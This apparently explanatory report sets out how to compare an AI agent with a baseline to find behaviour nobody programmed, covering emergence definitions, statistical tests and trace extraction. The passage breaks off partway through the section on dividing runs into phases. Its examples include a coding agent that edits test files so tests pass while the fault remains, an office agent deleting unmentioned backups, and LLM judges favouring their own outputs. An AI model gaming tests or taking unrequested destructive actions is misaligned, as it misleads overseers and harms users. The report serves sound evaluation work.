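# Comparing an AI system with a baseline to find behaviour nobody explicitly programmed

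## What does it mean that a behaviour was not explicitly programmed?

Comparing an AI system with a baseline can reveal behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed. Testers run the AI system and a second system, the baseline, on the same tasks, convert both runs into comparable records, and investigate behaviour that appears in the first system but rarely or never in the second. The method has no single founding paper and no settled name. It draws on artificial-life research, software testing, causal inference and recent work on language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools such as a file editor or a web browser.

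In this report, the system is the AI under test, including the model, the code around it, the prompt and the tools. The baseline is the system that testers compare it with, and they choose one that lacks the thing whose effect they want to study. A scenario is a fixed starting situation and task that both receive. Software writes a raw log of each run, and testers use the log to extract a trace, which is an ordered list of events that they can compare with another run.

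Suppose a company puts a new model into its coding agent and keeps the old agent as the baseline. Testers give both agents a software project with one failing test and ask them to make the test pass. In the traces, the old agent repairs the program, while the new agent often edits the test file instead, so the test passes but the fault remains. The testers would flag "edits a test file" for investigation.

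That flag shows that the two systems differ, but it doesn't show whether anyone programmed the new behaviour. The company may have added a line about updating old tests to the prompt in the same week, in which case the agent is following a written instruction.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

When a payroll program underpays someone because of a line a programmer wrote, a patient reader can find that line. A trained model has no such lines, because engineers write a training procedure and choose the data rather than writing the behaviour itself. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which produce the behaviour.

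R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-known case. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a score with two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. The company wrote, "We do not explicitly teach the model how to reason." During training, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the solutions grew longer, and the model began to stop, write "wait" and go back over earlier steps.

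Nobody wrote an instruction to go back over an earlier step, but the same solutions also contain behaviour that people did specify. The template around each question stated that the assistant first reasons and then answers, and the score for tags enforced this.

An explicit source, then, is something people wrote that calls for the behaviour. In a present-day agent it can sit in several places, and the coding agent could owe its test-editing to any of them:

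- the surrounding code, for instance a routine that regenerates test files after every change;
- the prompt;
- a tool description, the short text from which the model learns what a tool is for, which might recommend using the file editor to bring tests into line with the program;
- an instruction document attached to the task, such as a project's guide for contributors;
- a written specification, in which the developer sets down how its models ought to behave, and which may influence training without ever appearing in the agent's input.

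Training data and reward are not on the list of explicit sources because they shape behaviour without stating it. A model trained on thousands of solutions containing "wait" will tend to write "wait", though none of those solutions contains an instruction to do so. People usually write the code that computes a reward, but this code mostly turns an outcome into a number and leaves open how the model gets there. The boundary is not sharp, because some rewards do specify the behaviour. R1-Zero's score for tags did, so it makes sense to count it as an explicit source.

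OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour answers with creatures in them, and this caused much of the habit. The published parts of the prompt for that personality contained an instruction to use playful language but none to mention goblins, and the habit spread to answers given without the prompt. OpenAI later added a line to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported that the line explicitly forbids talk of goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

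### Nobody wrote it, nobody intended it, nobody predicted it

People who call a behaviour "emergent" or "unprogrammed" may mean that nobody wrote it, that nobody intended it, or that nobody foresaw it, and any one of these can be true without the others. DeepSeek's engineers did not write R1-Zero's habit of rechecking its work, but they had hoped for something like it. They left out human demonstrations because they hypothesised that freer training would bring out new ways of reasoning. An ordinary bug is written but unintended. Nobody wrote or intended the goblins and, going by OpenAI's account, nobody foresaw them. Engineers can also foresee a behaviour that they neither write nor want. DeepSeek chose not to let a neural network score R1-Zero's reasoning because it expected reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task.

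The claims that nobody wrote a behaviour, intended it or predicted it each need different evidence. To establish that nobody wrote it, someone has to read the code, the prompt and the other parts of the system that people wrote. Evidence of what the developers intended comes from design documents and their own reports. A claim about prediction needs a forecast made before the result. A paired comparison identifies candidate behaviours but doesn't provide any of this evidence by itself.

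The research literature often doesn't separate the claims. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes abilities that "were not anticipated or present in smaller models", which combines a claim about forecasts with a claim about a baseline. Luong (2014), in *Grammar-Based Set-Theoretic Formalization of Emergence in Complex Systems*, counted four uses of "emergence" in older work: unexpected properties of a whole, unexpected properties that also do harm, anything nobody can anticipate without running the system, and anything that arises from interactions and does not follow from the individual components. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found that writing on language models uses the word in two other ways, for sudden jumps in accuracy as models grow and for abilities a model was not explicitly trained to have.

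Krakauer and colleagues recount an example that shows why the mixture causes trouble. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The largest model can do something the smaller ones cannot, which is a difference from a baseline. It is less clear that the jump was unpredictable, because a later study found that some such jumps become gradual improvements under a more continuous measure of success, though how general that finding is remains in dispute. Neither point is evidence about whether anybody wrote rules for addition.

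### Design, observation and surprise

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated creatures and robots to study lifelike behaviour, had met the same confusion earlier. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that when a bank's accounting program does something odd, the programmer reaches for a debugger, but when a society of simulated agents does, researchers may solemnly record "emergent behaviour" and move on. They proposed a test with three conditions:

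- Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the global behaviour of the running system in a language L2.
- Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions in L1 and the behaviour in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

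Ronald and colleagues discuss Langton's ant, which walks on a grid, turns left on a black cell and right on a white one, and repaints each cell in the opposite colour. Those rules are all of L1. Within tens of thousands of moves, the ant starts to lay down a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely. The ant passes the test because none of the rules describes a highway and the observer is surprised. Their paper also considers a wall-following robot that has one routine for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles. The roboticist Luc Steels had considered its behaviour emergent because neither routine uses the category of distance from a wall. Ronald and colleagues answered that the behaviour fails their test, even though nobody wrote it, because anyone who knows the two routines can readily work out what they will do together.

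Surprise also wears off as observers learn more, even if the program stays the same. In 1987, simulated birds that followed three steering rules (keep apart, match your neighbours' heading, stay near them) produced lifelike flocks, and people regarded this as a clear case of emergence. By 1999, computer animators used the technique so widely that Ronald and colleagues thought people could stop calling it emergent.

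Trained systems pose the opposite problem, because the surprise never quite goes away. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors. It collects 72% of the items and the client is delighted, but the engineer still cannot explain in terms of sensors and motors how it does this. *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, also by Ronald and Sipper, describes a similar imagined case, in which a neural network recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% at city hall. The engineer eventually finds the cause in L2 terms, a change in the lighting, but cannot explain the failure in terms of neurons and weights. If success and failure are both surprising in this sense, surprise cannot help a tester decide which behaviours to investigate.

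This makes the test awkward to apply, because two testers with different experience could reach different verdicts on the same trace. Veloz (2021), in *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes*, also objects that the test lacks a formal definition of a language or of a difference between languages. Ronald and colleagues mention a partial fix, in which the observer writes down expectations in advance. Surprise then means a mismatch with a document that other people can check. A baseline goes further by replacing the observer's expectations with the recorded behaviour of another system.

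### Emergence as a subtraction

Aleš Kubík's definition of 2003 does without the observer. Brodu, in *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems*, quotes it: basic emergence is a property that agents can produce by interacting, and that "cannot be produced by summing behaviors of individual agents in the environment". Kubík models each agent as a grammar, a set of rules for writing symbols on a tape that all the agents share, so that a state of the world is a word on the tape. L_whole is the set of words that the agents write when they act together. To get L_sum, one works out what each agent would write alone and superimposes the results in every combination. The set of emergent states, L_ξ, is the difference:

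L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum

For example, two robots might share a storeroom with a heavy crate. Alone, each robot can only move or wait, so L_sum has four members: both move, both wait, the first moves while the second waits, and the reverse. Together, the robots can also push the crate jointly, but the aisle is too narrow for both to move at once. L_whole therefore contains the joint push and every combination except both moving. Subtracting L_sum from L_whole leaves only the joint push.

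The result does not depend on who is watching, but it does not show whether anyone programmed the push. If an engineer had written a routine that makes both robots push whenever both touch the crate, the push would still be in L_whole and missing from L_sum. The subtraction isolates behaviour that needs interaction. It can also miss things that many people would call emergent. Veloz gives the example of a living cell's ability to produce itself, which does not go beyond the actions its components perform.

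L_sum is also hard to compute. In earlier work using Kubík's approach, Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, got no further than simulated flocks of ten birds, for which L_sum already exceeded ten million states. The superimposition generates every combination of individual states, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with six possible states each have 6¹⁰ combinations, about 60 million. The superimposition also ignores the system's own rules, so it wastes work generating many illegal combinations, such as the two robots moving at once in the narrow aisle.

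Szabo and colleagues avoided this by not computing L_sum. They scored each state that occurred from 0 to 1 according to how strongly the birds were interacting and discarded the states with no interaction, which let them handle 4,096 birds. This method assumes that strong interaction is a sign of emergence, and they left measuring the method's accuracy to future work. They also compared the pattern of interactions in one flock with that of a reference flock of 20 birds in which flocking was already known to occur. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, list further gaps in Kubík's original scheme, including its lack of an explicit place for agents of different types and its unclear treatment of mobile agents.

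Testers cannot compute L_sum for an agent built on a language model, because nobody can enumerate what the model might write. In a paired comparison, they instead subtract what the baseline did on the same scenarios, which they can do with any two systems that run. This supports a weaker conclusion, because L_sum contains everything the parts could do alone, while the baseline's traces contain only what it happened to do in a limited number of runs. A behaviour missing from those traces may just be rare. Testers therefore flag a behaviour when it is markedly more frequent in the system's traces, even if the baseline sometimes shows it too.

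### Is the idea empty?

A sceptic can object that nothing a trained model does is explicitly programmed, since nobody wrote rules for its grammar, its French or its arithmetic. A description that fits every output gives no reason to investigate any of them. Krakauer and colleagues make a related complaint about the word "emergence". They point out that structure in a crystal arises from simple, near-identical parts that nobody adjusted, whereas training adjusts every component of a language model individually, and that plain words such as "learning" and "inference" describe most of the results well enough. They would keep "emergence" for cases in which a network solves a task using new and more compact internal representations, which outward behaviour alone cannot establish.

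The objection is right about the phrase on its own, but the phrase is short for a claim that also includes a baseline and a list of sources that somebody has searched. For example, a tester might claim that a new coding agent edits test files far more often than the old one, and that nothing in its code, prompt, tool descriptions or attached documents calls for this. A second tester could refute the claim by finding an instruction that the first one overlooked, or by rerunning the old agent and seeing it edit test files just as often. The comparison would not flag a model's French if the baseline writes French too.

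Whether a behaviour counts as new depends on the baseline, as the dispute over R1-Zero's use of "wait" shows. DeepSeek had presented a sudden rise in the word as an "aha moment" of training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, already produced "wait" and even "aha" when tested on 500 mathematics questions. Compared with that baseline, the behaviour became more frequent but was not new.

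Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, extended the comparison to 18 reinforcement-learning runs that began from models in which "wait" was almost absent. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs the word stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens (the pieces of words in which models read and write). The exception reached about six per 20,000, and Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in its starting model. By contrast, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning introduced the word into 13 of 14 models that lacked it. Reinforcement learning could make the word more frequent in models that already used it, in one open model raising it from about 5 to about 13 occurrences per thousand tokens. The claim that reinforcement learning gave models this word was therefore specific enough to test, and it turned out to be mostly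 wrong.

The objection is still partly right, because deciding whether a text "calls for" a behaviour takes judgement. A request for playful language does not call for goblins, but it hardly rules them out, and a specification that asks a model to be helpful could cover almost anything. A sensible rule is to require a source that is about as specific as the behaviour. Under this rule, an instruction to update outdated tests is an explicit source for "edits a test file", but an instruction to make the tests pass is not.

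### A rival criterion: information decomposition

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, would settle such disputes by measuring something else. Their tool, partial information decomposition, starts from the parts of a system and an outcome Y, and divides up the information that the parts carry about the outcome. With two parts, X₁ and X₂, there are four amounts:

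I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Either part alone gives the redundant information, and only the two together give the synergistic information. If two people each toss a fair coin and Y records whether the coins match, one coin gives no information about Y but both together determine it, so the one bit of information about Y is entirely synergistic. On this criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

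One of the tests that Riedl and Rosas set out closely resembles Kubík's subtraction. It takes how well some group-level signal V predicts its own value a few steps (ℓ) later, and subtracts what each part predicts about that later value by itself:

Ψ = I(V now; V after ℓ steps) − Σ I(part k now; V after ℓ steps)

A positive Ψ indicates synergy, but a negative one is inconclusive because information that several parts share is subtracted once for each of them. In an experiment by Riedl, ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Ψ was significantly above zero. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted the groups' success, but their interaction did.

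Applying the criterion also requires choices. The equation for two parts leaves one amount undetermined, so users must choose among several competing definitions of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not specify the parts, the outcome or the timescale either. In a language model, a "part" could be a neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) or a whole layer. The full decomposition becomes intractable at six or more variables.

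A synergy score can be computed without a second system or a search through prompts and documents. But synergy is a different property from the absence of an explicit source. A programmer can write the rule for matching coins in one line, and the program will show pure synergy even though its behaviour was explicitly programmed. Conversely, the goblins would have been just as unprogrammed if a single component of the model had produced them alone. A developer who worries that an agent has begun to do things nobody asked for would therefore learn little from its synergy score, and would still have to read the traces and the instructions.

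## How does a paired comparison work, from first run to flag?

The traces of a single agent show what it did, but often not what caused it to do so. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a paper from DeepMind, demonstrates this with two simple agents. Each had to collect a reward pill at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze, where the floor was either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor indicated which arm held the pill, while Agent B trained in mazes with every combination of floor and pill location.

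In mazes like those agent A was trained in, both agents went to the pill about 99% of the time, so an observer could not have told them apart. The researchers then moved the pill at random without changing the floor. Agent B still found it in more than 99% of runs, but agent A found it in only about half, because it had learned to follow the floor. In the notation of causal inference, agent A's P(goes left | pill on left) was 0.996, but its P(goes left | do(pill on left)) was 0.536. The "do" means that somebody puts the pill on the left regardless of the floor.

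In another maze, a cue at the entrance indicated which way to turn at the far end. An agent without any internal memory solved this about 98% of the time by using its position in the corridor as a reminder of the cue. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall halfway along, it reached the correct end in 11% of runs with one cue and in fewer than 1% with the other.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make the same argument about language-model agents in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Researchers often collect finished transcripts and ask a person or a model to name what went wrong, but someone reading a transcript cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. In the paper's own data on attacks against agents, for example, replies from services that the agent had called carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. This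 doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous. The share is high because people built the collection with service replies carrying the attack in 84.6% of its tasks.

Scores do not solve the problem either, because a coding agent that edits the test can score as well as one that repairs the program. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) give a similar example in *Position* and warn that reviewing a handful of runs is unreliable and invites confirmation bias.

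A paired comparison runs the system and a baseline in the same scenario, unlike the experiment by Déletang and colleagues, which kept the agent the same and changed the maze. If the system and the baseline differ in only one respect, that difference is the cause of any difference in behaviour too large to be due to chance.

### The rate difference

For a behaviour b and a scenario s, testers want to know

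Δ(b, s) = P(b occurs | system, s) − P(b occurs | baseline, s)

If an agent deletes a file in 30% of its runs on a scenario and the baseline does so in 10%, the difference is 20 percentage points. Testers can't learn either probability from a single run, because a language-model agent may act differently each time it starts from the same point. With one run on each side, the observed difference on a scenario can only be −1, 0 or 1. Testers therefore average these differences over many scenarios to estimate the average of Δ(b, s).

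An average can hide effects that point in opposite directions. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three language models to mark the same four texts out of 10, changing only the filename. One of them, Gemini 4 Argon, gave texts "from Chen" only 0.05 points less on average than texts "from Sergey", but it gave "Chen" 0.24 points more on one text and 0.35 points less on another. Testers who can run each scenario several times should also examine the results for each scenario separately.

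The rate difference also can't establish with certainty what would have happened in a particular run, such as whether the agent would have left the file alone if it had been the baseline. *Before the First Edit* (2026) explains that a separate run on the same task need not pass through the same states. In the repeated coding runs it cites, 13% to 14% of pairs by the same agent on the same task had one run that solved the task and one that didn't. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) calls two traces of the same model on the same task a "counterfactual pair", but only in an operational sense. A claim about one run needs both continuations to start from a common checkpoint, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp also recommend.

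### Setting up the runs

The example that runs through the rest of the procedure is invented, including its numbers. A company has put a new model into an office agent that files documents, answers email and tidies shared drives. The system is the agent with the new model, and the baseline is the same agent with the old one. The testers proceed as follows:

1. They state the question: does the new model make the agent do things that users did not ask for?
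2. They fix the baseline and write 100 scenarios, such as a full shared drive and a request to make room for a video.
3. They run the system and the baseline once on each scenario.
4. They extract a trace from each of the 200 logs.
5. They label the behaviours in each trace without knowing which agent produced it.
6. They count, for each of 40 behaviour labels, the scenarios in which only one of the agents showed the behaviour.
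7. They flag labels that are markedly more frequent in the system's traces.
8. They test the flagged behaviour on new scenarios.

The testers should write down the choices in this list before the first run, including the labels, the number of scenarios and the rule for flagging. Otherwise they can adjust the rule, without quite noticing, until something interesting passes it. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), for example, fixed 28 contrasts in writing before the main runs of its prompt comparison, marked the other 12 as exploratory and corrected the results for all 40.

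*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes software that carries out the runs. The researcher specifies a complete baseline and a set of conditions that each override part of it. Hagar used the software to study how an agent's stored memories about a user affect which sources it cites on the 2026 US midterm elections. Across 3,000 runs with six models, a memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. The search tool returned the same prepared results in every condition, so the memories could only have changed what the agents did with those results.

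Several of the software's precautions would suit the office agent too. Every run starts in a fresh workspace, so files from one run cannot affect the next. The software ignores any instruction files on the researcher's computer, which an agent might otherwise load automatically. It can also shuffle the order of the runs, which matters because a provider may update a model without notice. If the testers ran the baseline on Monday and the system on Thursday, they could mistake a Wednesday update for an effect of the new model.

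Software then reduces each log to a trace, such as "lists the files on the drive, deletes a file, uploads the video", and labelling can start.

### Labelling without knowing which run is which

A labeller who expects the new model to be reckless may label an ambiguous deletion as reckless in the new model's traces but reasonable in the old model's. Medical trials can have the same problem. According to earlier reviews cited in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received overestimated the treatment's effect by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

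Language models now do much of this labelling, and they are not neutral either. In Popov's experiment, changing only the filename moved the average mark for one text by up to 0.85 points out of 10. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate selections of story elements on a seven-point scale. The average rating was about 4.9 when the prompt labelled a selection as the model's own and about 4.5 when it labelled the selection as another language model's. The selection's true source had almost no effect on the rating.

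The testers should therefore remove the names of agents, models and versions from the traces, and shuffle the traces before anyone labels them. This won't completely hide which system produced each trace. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that models ranking answers to medical questions favoured their own model's answers by 1.24 places on average, even with the names hidden. Revealing the names reduced this preference by 0.09 places. The models were probably responding to style, formatting or ways of reasoning.

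Chae and colleagues had models select story elements from ready-made sentences, so the selections carried no writing style. When the models rated these selections with no author named, their preference for their own largely disappeared once the analysis controlled for quality and for how strictly each model rated. This is a reason to label from plain lists of events, without the agent's own commentary. Even a plain list can reveal its source, though. A simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

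For some labels, the testers can avoid the problem by writing a short program. In the office example, where the label is "deletes a backup nobody mentioned", a program can check whether a file in the backup folder has disappeared and whether the user's request named the file or the folder. It will apply the same rule to both agents. The testers should decide whether a request to "delete anything old" counts as mentioning a backup before they see how often such requests come up.

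### Counting the pairs

The system deletes an unmentioned backup in 12 of its 100 runs, and the baseline does so in 3. In two scenarios both agents do it. The full count is:

| | Baseline deletes a backup | Baseline does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System deletes a backup | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| System does not | 1 | 87 | 88 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The estimated rate difference is 12% − 3%, or 9 percentage points. It comes entirely from the 11 scenarios in which the agents behaved differently, which statisticians call discordant pairs. Ten differed in one direction and one in the other, so (10 − 1)/100 gives the same 9 percentage points.

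McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only these pairs. Suppose the new model makes no difference to the rate of deletion. Then a discordant pair is as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With n discordant pairs, of which m go in the less common direction, the exact two-sided version is

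p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. (If the split is even, p is 1.) For the office agent, n is 11 and m is 1, so p = 2 × (1 + 11)/2048, which is about 0.012.

The p-value does not depend on the total number of scenarios, so it cannot replace the rate difference. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a case with 20 pairs in which one method succeeds alone 8 times and the other once. The difference is 35 percentage points, with p = 0.039. The same counts among 2,000 pairs would give the same p-value, but the difference would be about a third of a percentage point.

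The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false alarm rate in 9,595 settings with no real difference. At a nominal 5% level, the rate averaged only 2.0%. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5% in their settings. For the office agent, the mid-p value is 0.006 instead of 0.012. Testers should pick one version in advance, because the choice can decide a close case. In a study of 21 children with a 7 to 1 split, the exact p-value was 0.070 and the mid-p value was 0.039.

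### Why a low p-value is only a lead

On its own, 0.012 would be fairly good evidence, but the testers screened 40 behaviours. If the new model had changed nothing and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would get two false alarms on average, and they would naturally notice those and overlook the other 38 results.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests: 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the probability of at least one false alarm at 5% or below, because that probability can't exceed the sum of the separate tests' false-alarm probabilities, even when some behaviours tend to occur together. The office result misses the corrected threshold by a factor of nearly ten. To pass with one scenario still going the other way, the system would have needed to delete a backup when the baseline didn't in 14 scenarios, rather than 10.

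The same problem arises in *GameEngineBench* (2026), which compares coding agents on 110 tasks and runs 55 McNemar tests between pairs of agent configurations. In one pair, Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 solved 8 that Claude Fable 5 failed (p = 0.024). Correcting for the 55 tests with Holm's method raises p to 0.482, so the benchmark treats the two as tied. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/55, the next with 0.05/54 and so on. It protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni's method does and misses fewer real differences.

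The number of tests has to include every behaviour the testers examined, not just those they report. Sometimes nobody knows that number. If a tester reads through the traces, is struck by the deletions and only then invents a label for them, the tester has in effect picked the most striking of an unknown number of possible labels.

The office testers could insist on a threshold of 0.00125 at this stage, but they would miss many real differences. A more lenient first pass makes sense if a second test follows. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, argue this for small medical studies, where a false alarm leads only to another trial and a strict threshold might discard a useful treatment. The testers might flag any behaviour with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 and a rate difference of at least 5 percentage points. "Deletes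 a backup nobody mentioned" meets both conditions, so they flag it as a lead that still needs confirming.

The minimum difference matters most in large studies, where even trivial effects reach statistical significance. In Popov's experiment, which used marks out of 10, GPT-6.1 Sol marked texts carrying a rival model's name 0.021 points lower than texts with a neutral filename. With 3,648 marks from that model, this tiny difference had a p-value of 0.007.

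### Confirming the lead

The testers write 100 new scenarios, run both agents again and test only the flagged behaviour. This time the system alone deletes a backup in 9 scenarios and the baseline alone in 1. The exact p-value is 0.021, which is below the ordinary threshold of 0.05. That threshold applies because they are testing only one behaviour, which they chose before these runs began. The estimated difference is 8 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 2 to 14. They can reasonably conclude that the new model deletes unmentioned backups more often on scenarios of this kind, though the size of the increase is still quite uncertain.

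They could not have got this from a closer analysis of the original scenarios, because they picked the behaviour for its high count there, and part of a high count is often luck. For the same reason, they should not add the two sets together and report a split of 19 to 2. If they test several flagged behaviours, they also need a stricter threshold. With three, the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.017, and a p-value of 0.021 would no longer be significant.

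A lead that fails this test may still be real. Even if the true rates were exactly those seen in the original set, a new set of 100 scenarios would give a p-value below 0.05 only about three times in four. The true difference is probably somewhat smaller than the one first observed, which makes a miss more likely. Testers who care about a lead should use a confirmation set larger than the original.

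New material can also show whether a result was peculiar to the old material. Popov wrote all four of the original texts, so the differences between them might have been peculiar to that small collection. For a second study, registered in advance, Popov had three language models write 90 new texts. The filename still affected the marks, and its effects again varied from text to text.

### Behaviour that never appears in the baseline

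Suppose instead that the baseline had not deleted a single unmentioned backup in 100 runs. The behaviour may still just be rare there. If its true rate is π and the runs are independent, the probability of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson set this equal to a small probability α and solve for the rate, which gives an upper limit:

π_upper = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05 and n = 100, the limit is 2.95%. For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a well-known shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of cases. So 100 runs without a deletion are compatible with a baseline that deletes a backup in about 3% of runs. When testers describe a behaviour as "absent from the baseline", they should therefore include the rate, as in "none in 100 runs, so probably below 3% on scenarios like these". The limit applies to the average over such scenarios, and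 the baseline may behave quite differently on a kind of scenario that nobody included.

A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not appearing in 100 runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that reducing this chance to below 5% takes 299 runs. Showing that the system differs from the baseline takes more runs. Even if the baseline never shows the behaviour, McNemar's test needs six discordant pairs, all in the same direction, to give a p-value below 0.05. At a rate of 1%, the testers would need about 600 scenarios to expect six such pairs.

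Clean results are especially weak evidence that a rare behaviour has become rarer. Kaur considers a test in which a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time is 0.77 times as likely to produce this result as one that does so half as often, so the result barely distinguishes the two. If the worse model's rate is 1% instead, the same result is strong evidence that the tested model is the better one.

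Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, met this problem with two versions of the open model Qwen3-8B. They had fine-tuned one version to compare secret passwords or tokens in a way that always takes the same time, because the running time of an ordinary comparison can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 runs, each version typically made no mistakes, which puts both error rates below about 0.15% but does not show whether the fine-tuning helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had.

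Their method, ALE, needs far fewer. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. ALE measures how the fine-tuning changed the logarithms of these probabilities, then reverses the change and exaggerates it:

log p_α = log p_base + α (log p_base − log p_tuned) − log Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the original. At larger values, the suppressed mistake becomes common enough to count. The researchers label about 1,000 runs at one such value and use the results to extrapolate the mistake's rate in the two real models. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement.

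This could help testers who already know which rare behaviour worries them and have full access to the probabilities of two closely related models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. It would not work for the office agent if its old and new models split text into different tokens, or if their provider kept the probabilities private. The company would then have to pay for more runs, or accept that its comparison cannot detect differences in rare behaviour.

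## How is a raw log turned into a trace that can be compared?

When the office agent deletes a file, its log may record several lines of the model's reasoning, a tool call with its arguments, the operating system's reply and the number of tokens used. If a second run deletes the same file, the wording of the reasoning, the time and the name of the temporary folder will all be different, so a line-by-line comparison would show differences nearly everywhere. Software therefore has to discard most of each log, and the comparison between the system and the baseline can't detect differences in the discarded parts.

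*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* describes a complete method for turning raw logs into comparable traces. The paper measures the effect of a skill, a short document of procedures, templates and examples that users can attach to an agent. The system is a coding agent with a skill attached, and the baseline is the same agent without it. The researchers' software parses each log into events, standardises the names in them, divides each run into phases, aligns the two runs and records where they differ.

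### From log entries to events

The parser turns each entry in the log into an event with five fields:

e = (t, type, reasoning, tool input, tool output)

The value t is the event's position in the run, and the type is read, write, execute, search or think. Where possible, the parser also identifies the file that a tool call concerned. It puts file paths into a standard form, since two runs in the folders "run-17" and "run-18" would otherwise appear to have no files in common.

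*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceProbe, a tool for comparing coding agents. TraceProbe stores paths relative to the project folder for the same reason. It also needs an adapter for each agent program. Claude Code may spread one model response over several log entries, while OpenCode, an open-source alternative, keeps comparable information in one place. Without the adapters, Claude Code could appear to take more steps just because of how it writes its logs.

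TraceProbe has nine event types, including separate ones for planning, fetching and starting a sub-agent. It also labels each action by its effect. A write that lasts until the end of the run is labelled "survived", while one that a later write to the same file overwrites is labelled "reverted". This distinction matters for a label like "edits a test file", because an agent may change a test briefly to diagnose a fault and then restore it. Testers should decide in advance whether a temporary edit counts.

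Event types can also create false differences. Some agents open files with a dedicated tool, while others type a command such as "cat" into a shell. If the parser labels the first a read and the second an execution, two agents that looked at the same file will seem to have behaved differently. Shu and colleagues found that agents used shell commands where a dedicated tool was available in 15.0% of successful runs and 14.9% of failed ones. They concluded that the choice of shell commands mainly reflects the conventions of the software around the model.

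The order of events in a log can also be misleading. Anand, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* that when a request passes through many cloud services, flattening its trace into a sequence often loses information about what ran in parallel. The same problem arises when an agent starts three searches at once. Their order in the log may depend on which finished first, so it makes sense to treat them as an unordered group.

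### Dividing a run into phases

Counterfactual Trace Auditing next divides each trace into phases, using fixed rules:

- Orientation covers searching, reading and reasoning before the first write.
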